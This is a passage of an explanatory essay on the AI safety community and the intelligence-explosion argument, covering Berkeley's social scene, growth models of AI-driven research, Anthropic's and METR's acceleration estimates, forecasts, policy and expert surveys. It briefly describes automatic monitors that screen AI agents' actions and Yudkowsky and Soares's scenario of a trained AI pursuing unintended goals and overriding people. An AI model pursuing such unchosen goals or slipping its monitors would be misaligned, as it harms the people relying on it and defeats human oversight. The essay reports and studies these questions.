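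Yudkowsky has since said that he meant something different by the example. He was thinking of a machine whose makers try to give it good goals, but which ends up pursuing a goal nobody chose, such as making tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. Better instructions would save the world in the popular story, but they would not help if training had left the machine with some other goal. LessWrong's editors renamed their entry on the subject "squiggle maximizer" to make this clearer. The new name is more accurate, but it lacks the household object that made the story easy to repeat.

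The paperclip story is as memorable as Yudkowsky wanted his 1996 pamphlet on the singularity to be. As a result, both converts and critics often respond to the short version. For example, a critic who asks why a brilliant machine would want something as stupid as paperclips has missed the point of the original example.

### Why people move to Berkeley

Newcomers can read the forums from anywhere, but many AI safety jobs are in Berkeley. METR and Yudkowsky's institute have offices there. So does Constellation, a research centre that houses several AI safety organisations and has run fellowships. Lighthaven, a conference campus run by the team behind LessWrong, is a few miles from the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic.

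Being in the Bay Area can change a career quickly. Max, a student in Asya's collection, met someone at a retreat who offered him a place as a teaching assistant at Redwood Research's training course, with three weeks to learn the material. He came to the Bay Area expecting to stay three days. He stayed for six weeks, became an intern and later got a job through someone he had met there.

Asya suspects that such events make a new career seem like a real possibility to people who have only discussed it in the abstract online, and finds that an event can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good. If so, the company helps persuade people, along with the arguments. One Harvard student joined a reading group on AI safety, thought the members were "extremely cool" and made most of his close friends there. As language models improved, he became convinced that the problem was urgent.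 He had good reasons to change his mind, but any other conclusion would also have meant disagreeing with his friends.

Living together strengthens this effect. Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei when Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, and Sandberg had lodged with Bostrom in Oxford. Housemates can learn an idea well by arguing about it every evening, but someone who comes to doubt it may risk losing their home and friends as well as their job. People who cannot move are also at a disadvantage, especially for jobs such as running programmes, because employers want someone who already knows the field and often find that person through friends.

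The community also has a winter festival. In 2011 Arnold invited nineteen friends to a New York flat to sing about the first winter campfires and sit together in the dark. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes the December 2025 festival in a Berkeley music hall, with nearly 500 people, a live band and a choir of 28. The chandeliers went out one by one as the songs moved from the distant past to the future. At the darkest point Arnold told the audience, "Guys… I don't think we're gonna make it." The listeners included employees of organisations that build AI or try to contain it, who usually discuss that risk as a probability and could grieve over it together that evening.

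### Harm in close-knit groups

It is hard to complain about a colleague who is also a friend, housemate or partner. In February 2023 Time magazine reported several women's accusations of sexual harassment and abuse within effective altruism. A trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity behind several of the movement's main organisations, resigned that month. The charity hired an outside law firm to investigate how its staff had handled complaints.

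Duncan reports that former participants in some of the rationalists' psychological workshops call the workshops coercive, and that members of a splinter group have been linked to six deaths. He is a critic writing a personal essay. The splinter group had turned against the Berkeley organisations years before most of the deaths, so its crimes are poor evidence about ordinary LessWrong readers. But a few people did take ideas from this community to violent extremes after cutting themselves off from anyone who might have restrained them.

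Violence has also come from people on the community's edges. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Transformer reports that PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

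Fear can also do less visible harm. By 2025 Arnold put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%, and he worried that his festival no longer helped people think about extinction in a healthy way. He returned to help reshape it, and the organisers added a firepit gathering afterwards for anyone who did not want to go straight home.

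## The argument becomes a company measurement and a public warning, 2023–2026

When Arnold told a Berkeley audience in December 2025 that he didn't think people would survive, AI companies were already using their own models to do parts of their research. Good's feedback loop had been a thought experiment for sixty years, but companies could now try to measure it, and their figures soon became news.

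### The feedback loop in software

In the current form of the argument, a company trains a model that can do AI research and runs many copies of it. The copies find better training methods, the company uses these to train a better model, and copies of that model take over the research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a widely read version in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He quoted Good but replaced the single ultraintelligent machine with hundreds of millions of human-level ones. He thought they could fit a decade of algorithmic progress, a gain of at least 100,000-fold, into a year or less.

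*Three types of intelligence explosion* separates this loop from two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI helps manufacture more of them. The software loop could run fastest, because nobody has to build a factory to use a better training method.

Let *A* be the efficiency of the software. If *A* doubles, a company can get the same ability from half the computing power. Let *R* be the amount of research effort. A simple model of progress is

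growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*ᵃ × *A*⁻ᵇ

Here the growth rate is a percentage per year and *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if *a* is 1, but raises it by only 41% if *a* is 0.5. The exponent *b* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* gives

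growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*ᵃ⁻ᵇ

Growth therefore speeds up only if *a* is greater than *b*. If they are equal, *A* grows at a steady percentage rate, and if *a* is smaller, growth slows. (The corresponding threshold in Bostrom's equation was a difference of 1, because his equation describes units gained per year instead of percentages.)

For example, suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and the first doubling of *A* takes a year. Twice as many AI researchers would double the growth rate, but harder problems would divide it by 1.41, so the next doubling would take 8.5 months. If the exponents were swapped, the extra researchers would raise the growth rate by 41% but harder problems would halve it, so the next doubling would take 17 months.

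Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose that research effort is the square root of labour multiplied by computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same while labour grows with *A*, effort grows only with the square root of *A*. This halves the effect of *a*, so growth speeds up only if *a*/2 is greater than *b*. In the first case *a*/2 equals *b*, so growth no longer speeds up.

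| Case | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5, with the computing bottleneck | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 75 years |

The bottleneck could be even tighter. If effort is the harmonic mean of labour and computing power, and the two start out equal, an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double the effort.

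Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how tight the computing bottleneck is, using records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two statistical models to the data. The first implied that extra labour can make up for scarce computing power. The second implied that it cannot, because it assumed that useful experiments grow along with the leading AI models. The same records therefore support either an explosion or a bottleneck, depending on whether that assumption is made.

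Whitfill also worked with eight other economists on a paper about these feedback effects. In a note for METR (2026), the nonprofit that tests AI models, he and Tom Cunningham explain why they avoid the popular term "recursive self-improvement". Some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for research done without people. As a result, people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

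The economists considered several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power. They found none of the evidence overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a reason to keep measuring, but it is much weaker than a forecast that the acceleration will happen.

### Anthropic measures its own research

In June 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own use of AI in *When AI builds itself*. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, "recursive self-improvement" then "erupted on social media". That article reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company's coding tool appeared. The headline in The Decoder put the share above 90%. Code per employee had risen eightfold.

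Neither figure measures the speed of research, since a programmer can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR used standard economic assumptions to argue that the eightfold rise still implied coding agents had more than doubled what individual researchers could do. Anthropic also found that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was much worse at deciding which goals to pursue.

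In September the company introduced an index of how much of its research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method:

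1. Staff drew about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. They sorted these into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated the AI's role on a scale from AL0, meaning no AI, to AL5, meaning that the AI works entirely alone.

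By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading work corresponds to AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

The 26% is Claude's share of the work, not the increase in research speed. If all tasks took equally long and Claude finished its 26% instantly, while people did everything else at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude also helps with most other tasks, which could raise the gain, but people need time to check its work. The ratings are also weakened by the fact that Claude both supplied the evidence and rated its own importance.

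People see little of this activity. One automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and passed roughly the 50 most urgent to human reviewers.

OpenAI has published less information that outsiders can compare. In September it reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. This describes the length of the tasks the systems can complete, but not what share of OpenAI's research they do or how much sooner the company finishes a new model because of them.

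### METR investigates Anthropic

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in a May review of a company report that relied partly on a staff survey. It objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also noted that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

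METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff. It also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

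The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Estimates of the current pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Such an index also favours tasks with clear answers, where Claude is strongest. Claude could improve greatly on those tasks while improving much less at deciding what to study.

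METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR's staff saw that evidence, so their judgement deserves more weight than a press release. But they wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check which one fits best.

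The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when AI plausibly makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

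Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Suppose better software normally supplies half of a model's improvement and more computing power supplies the other half. To double the total while computing power grows as before, software must contribute three times as much. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of this, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she guesses that Anthropic's researchers now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

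Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra finds the match surprisingly close, but METR had criticised staff surveys of this kind in May. It is also disputed how much overall progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's earlier estimate that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the fourfold gain staff had reported, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood guessed that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. Because these estimates differ so widely, knowing how fast researchers work isn't enough to tell how close an intelligence explosion is.

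### A test that the models failed

In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. The models included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

The six models included the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's main public evidence came from Anthropic's version of that index, so the test is a reason to doubt that a rising score proves a model can do a whole job.

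Epoch's result is compatible with METR's because METR estimated how fast people and AI make progress together, whereas Epoch compared models with an employee. AI that runs experiments quickly can speed up a research team even if people still choose the experiments. Epoch's result is evidence against the idea that AI can already replace a company's researchers, though the tasks Epoch tested may differ from the work of training new models.

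### Forecasts of automated research

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have both given dates for fully automated research. Lermen (2026) quotes them in a preprint on recursive self-improvement and cautions that companies have commercial reasons to make such statements. At METR, Kwa built a simpler forecasting model in February. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a forecast that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made by extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude does.

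| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032 |
| Pachocki | 2026 | A fully automated research system by 2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | 60% chance of AI research without people by the end of 2028 |
| Todd | November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year |

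Todd's dates are about five years earlier than Kwa's, but they depend on a single company's trend continuing. They also have the same weakness as Anthropic's index, in which Claude rated its own role.

Mowshowitz, a longtime member of the rationalist community, was surprised that METR's finding surprised anyone. He notes that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by only 15% to 30%. That is evidence that not everyone in this circle always expected the fastest outcome.

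Extending METR's estimate forward gives even earlier dates. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding. She rightly calls this the naive extrapolation. Under the growth equation, progress can double in speed and then stop accelerating, and a year of data is not enough to distinguish such a burst from the start of an explosion.

### Oxford's version and the mainstream's

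*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. The paper, written for Forethought, continues the Oxford tradition that Bostrom and Ord established, but it rejects the common view that everything depends on alignment. On that view, people either lose control for good or get a friendly superintelligence that solves their other problems.

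MacAskill and Moorhouse list further "grand challenges". A small group that controls superintelligence could seize power. Governments might have to deal with new weapons, the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space in quick succession. People could ask aligned AI for help with some of these challenges, but others might arrive before such help exists or leave little time to act. This weakens Bostrom's 2003 argument for building superintelligence soon to protect people from the dangers of other technologies, since superintelligence might itself produce several of those dangers at once.

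GovAI's paper came out in September 2026. GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute, but the list of authors reaches well beyond Oxford:

- Hilary Greaves is an Oxford philosopher who founded the Global Priorities Institute.
- Clark and Pachocki work at the Bay Area companies whose research the paper discusses.
- Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto helped to develop the learning methods behind modern AI, and none of them came from either community.
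- Eric Horvitz of Microsoft helped to run the sceptical 2009 meeting at Asilomar.
- Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia.

The paper argues that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that copies of an AI able to replace them could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. It cites preliminary evidence that this extra labor would outweigh the slowing effects of diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. It recommends that governments place auditors inside AI companies, require reports on how much research AI does, and consider limiting how fast AI gains new abilities. It also recommends preparing ways to shut down risky experiments and to verify an international agreement.

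The mix of authors shows that the argument now has support from people who built careers in AI long before they worried about superintelligence, but not that most AI researchers agree. Two of the authors also work for companies that profit when investors believe AI is about to improve very quickly.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton had told Bostrom in 2015 that he expected AI no sooner than 2070. In May 2023 he left Google and told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. A technical reason he gave in interviews that spring was that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it almost at once, which human brains cannot do. Bostrom had made much the same argument about copying in 1998, but Hinton could now cite systems like GPT-4, which contained far more knowledge than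 any person.

Bengio, who had suspected in 2015 that progress in AI might stall, told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he had once expected human-level AI to take many decades or even centuries. He now thought it might take only a few years or decades.

Both men had known the argument for years. They mainly changed their view of how soon it would matter, and the success of ChatGPT influenced them more than any new philosophical paper did. Their opinions carry weight because they understand the technology and had reasons to be proud of it. But those opinions are not direct evidence about whether software can drive an intelligence explosion, which depends on quantities that nobody had measured in 2023.

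### From one-sentence warnings to a proposed ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4. Musk, Russell and Bengio signed. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement beginning, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

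The sentence compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention superintelligence or explain how extinction would happen. That helped it attract signatures from people who disagreed about almost everything else. It also did not commit signatories to any particular policy, so the heads of AI companies could sign it and continue building their systems.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that became a bestseller. They argue that companies grow AI by training it and do not choose its goals piece by piece. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people also want sweet food without calories and sex without children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to similarly give an AI goals its makers never intended, and they expect a superintelligence with such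 goals to use the Earth for them instead of keeping people alive. They want an international ban on building superintelligence, with inspections of data centres.

The comparison with evolution makes it plausible that an AI will develop unintended goals, but engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, test a model and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that testing is safe only while the machine is too weak to win a conflict, and that nobody can try again if safety methods fail on a stronger one. The title therefore depends on the claim that these methods will not carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones, which is less certain than the title suggests.

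In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but not the heads of the leading AI companies. The word "superintelligence" had not appeared in the institute's 2015 letter.

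A few people spread the warning through public protest. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023, has held demonstrations outside AI companies and summits. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Resignations also kept public attention on the subject, including Leike's from OpenAI in 2024 and Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic in September 2026.

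That same month Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. METR published its estimate in November, and ABC News reported it alongside his appeal in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The question that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over on a mailing list was now in the general news, and Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his own company, by METR's estimate, was accelerating AI development.

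### Governments take up the idea

Transformer reports in *When AI starts writing itself* that a White House national security memorandum and the EU's AI Act both treat AI that develops better AI as a serious concern. RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s, went further in September 2026 with a strategy for America's "uncertain path to superintelligence".

Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 473* that RAND had compared seven strategies and recommended that the United States keep its options open. The strategies include racing ahead, developing superintelligence jointly with China, and a worldwide halt that inspectors could verify. The most desperate is to build fortified settlements where some people might survive if everything else failed. The choice depends partly on whether one country could gain a decisive lead, which was also the main issue between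 Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008. Clark thought American policy came closest to acceleration, and compared it to improving a car's engine while ignoring the brakes.

RAND also has a link with Oxford through Jason Matheny, who became its chief executive in 2022 and had earlier worked at Bostrom's institute. This may help explain why RAND took up the subject, but by then governments had other reasons to care about AI, including cyberattacks and competition over chips.

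The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after a summit in September 2026, and Axios used the words "super intelligence" in its headline. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Both leaders could discuss AI without believing in an intelligence explosion.

### Marketing, politics and missing evidence

Some critics think the warnings distract from harm AI already does. After the pause letter of March 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that it concentrated on imaginary future minds. They wanted rules to address the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the power of AI companies. Governments can deal with both kinds of danger, but lawmakers have limited time, so the objection has some force even if the future danger is real.

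Others see the warnings as marketing. A company that calls its product powerful enough to threaten humanity is also telling investors that the product is powerful. In October 2023 Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction so that regulation would burden competitors who release their models openly. The marketing charge is plausible for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public while publishing figures on how much research Claude did.

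The details fit the marketing explanation less well. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration below two, although it was less sure in the private version. A company interested only in excitement would have chosen the higher figure. Anthropic also warned in its share sale documents, where false statements can bring lawsuits, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Marketing may still affect when and how companies release such figures, but it cannot account for Hinton's warning, which he gave after leaving Google.

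The political charge concerns money and access. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through a fellowship run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Clark described his fear of AI systems that were beginning to help design their successors.

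There is an organised campaign, with donors, trained staff and Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, opposes it. The fund started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict rules for AI. Spending on both sides shows that companies expect the rules to affect their profits, but it is not evidence about the values of *a* and *b*.

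The most useful criticism is about access to evidence. Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without most of the material behind it. Mowshowitz believes the verdict and wants more disclosure for that reason. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Whitfill and Cunningham's paper lists figures that companies could release voluntarily, which would let outside economists estimate the strength of the feedback themselves.

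## How far people in the field judge for themselves

Anyone outside METR who accepts that Anthropic's models have been improving twice as fast as before must take much of the claim on trust, because Anthropic kept most of the evidence private. Adopting a belief because trusted people hold it, without checking their reasons, is called deference. People defer on most subjects because they don't have time to check everything. But an opinion adopted this way adds no new evidence, and people who count it as new evidence become too confident.

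### When agreement is evidence

Suppose ten people study a claim independently, and each has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer. A "yes" from any one of them is 7/3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If all ten say yes, even odds become

(7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 to 1.

If only the first person studied the claim and the other nine copied, all ten still say yes, but the odds are only 7 to 3. Most real groups fall between complete copying and complete independence. If the ten took their views from three people who had worked independently, the odds are about 13 to 1.

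Copying can be sensible for each person and still mislead the group. People might, for example, announce their verdicts in turn, each with private evidence that is right 70% of the time. If the first two say yes, a third person whose own evidence points to no is outnumbered two to one, and reasonably says yes. Everyone after that is in the same position, so later verdicts add no information. Economists call this an information cascade. If people trust their own evidence whenever the earlier verdicts balance out, the group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, however many people join it. If 101 people with the same quality of evidence judged independently, the majority would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

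Deference works best where mistakes come to light. Passengers can trust aircraft engineers because investigators study crashes and publish what went wrong, but nobody has been able to compare a forecast about superintelligence with the outcome. A newcomer may still do well to follow someone better informed, since a person who would be right 55% of the time alone should act on the opinion of someone who is right 70% of the time. Deference does harm when people repeat that opinion as their own independent judgement. They can avoid this by saying both what they concluded alone and what they believe after listening to others.

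The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 experts to give their own views rather than defer to others. Four of them thought that people in the field do not think for themselves enough. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring", and Alex Turner complained about "hero worship" of a few leaders. Jamie Bernardi added that these leaders' judgement now affects government policy.

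The experts agreed less on other questions. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models, and four expected something quite different. Seven largely accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two rejected it. The interviewer had looked for a range of opinions but was still surprised by how much they disagreed. But all 17 already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI took part. The interviews show that the experts thought independently about how a disaster might happen, but we cannot tell from them how each person first came to take the risk seriously.

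### Who writes papers with whom

Ahmed and her colleagues described AI safety as a single epistemic community. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used publication records to measure how separate it is from AI ethics, whose researchers study harms such as biased decisions and surveillance. They searched 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They then sorted these papers, and the people who wrote them, by the terms the papers used.

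Among people with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, compared with the roughly 51% expected if researchers had chosen partners without regard to field.

Roytburg and Miller's other main result is weaker. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the fields. In their detailed results, they report a similar figure for people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. In most research networks, a few prolific people connect many of the others, so this result is little evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

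Ethics researchers are also about as close to safety researchers as they are to one another. In the network, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers.

The sorting method limits what the study can show. Its safety terms include "jailbreaking", "interpretability" and "human feedback", so a researcher who teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests counts as a safety researcher whatever they think about superintelligence. Also, 51% of the people in the network had used terms from both lists. The published percentages match a calculation with only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller apparently left these people out or put them in one of the two groups.

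The choice of conferences matters too. Two of the 12 specialise in ethics, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and blog posts, and so missed much of the work by people who learned the argument on LessWrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead gathered safety papers from laboratories and individual researchers, and compared 1,780 of them with 1,770 papers on ethics. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, although they mostly write papers separately.

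*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and found that the technical ones collaborated less across disciplines. It recruited mainly through a conference that exists to bring the two fields together, so the separation may be greater elsewhere.

Safety researchers mostly write papers with one another, so a paper's co-authors, who read it most closely, seldom come from the field where many of its critics work. This doesn't prove that safety researchers defer to one another, since specialists in most subjects write with other specialists.

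### What AI researchers believe

If belief in the danger spread only through a close-knit community, AI researchers outside it should mostly reject the idea. Several surveys have measured their views.

In 2012 and 2013 the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups and received 170 replies. The median reply gave an even chance that machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" by 2040. People who had attended two Oxford conferences on general AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average, while researchers from a list of the hundred most cited in AI put it at 8%. Bostrom's institute had organised one of those conferences, so the more worried group had also been more exposed to his arguments.

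Oren Etzioni thought such samples misrepresented the field. In 2016 he polled the fellows of the AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, which gives that title to distinguished members. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out at the time that he had asked when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. The answers fit the earlier survey quite well, because people who gave human-level AI an even chance by 2040 would mostly have expected superintelligence after 2041, more than 25 years away.

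Katja Grace's project, AI Impacts, has run the largest series of surveys. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher standard than the one Müller and Bostrom used.

| Year | Researchers who answered | Even chance of such machines by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
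|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the answers from the 2024 round as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The expected date for advanced AI had already moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was released. Researchers seem to have been reacting to new AI systems, since the philosophical argument had barely changed that year.

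The dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some participants about tasks and others about the full automation of labour. The median date was 2047 for every task but 2116 for every occupation. Since an occupation is a collection of tasks, the two dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the 69-year gap to framing, and adds that people optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to take part.

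Critics also object to the questions about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Tom Dietterich, a researcher who had received a grant from Musk's gift, declined to participate because he thought the framing promoted the idea of existential risk. Grace defends the survey's methods in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*. Four different wordings of the extinction question produced similar answers, so it is unlikely that one odd phrase caused the result. But this does not address Dietterich's objection, because all four wordings raise the possibility of extinction.

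People also find very small probabilities hard to express. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve forecasts, asked members of the public how likely extinction was. When it asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of unlikely events, the median estimate fell by a factor of several hundred thousand. AI researchers may be more careful with numbers, but their median of 5% is better evidence that they do not dismiss the danger than that the true chance is near 5%.

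Answers also vary widely around the median. On one extinction question in the 2023 survey, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. The community's leaders are even more worried. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A reader commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who worry about present harms call themselves AI ethicists and would probably not attend such a summit.

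Experts on AI risk also disagree about which dangers matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to pick the three areas out of 24 that concerned them most for the years up to 2030. Only 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% picked the concentration of power, which came second. If most of these experts had taken their priorities from the same few leaders, their choices should have been more alike. But a question about such a short period leaves out much of what worries people about superintelligence.

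### Does unfamiliarity explain doubt?

Researchers may doubt the danger because they have never studied the argument. Field (2025) investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. The 111 who took part rated how well they knew several terms. Of these, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a thesis Bostrom put forward in 2012, and 77% had at most heard of coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004.

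People who knew the terms less well tended to worry less. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that doubt about the risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

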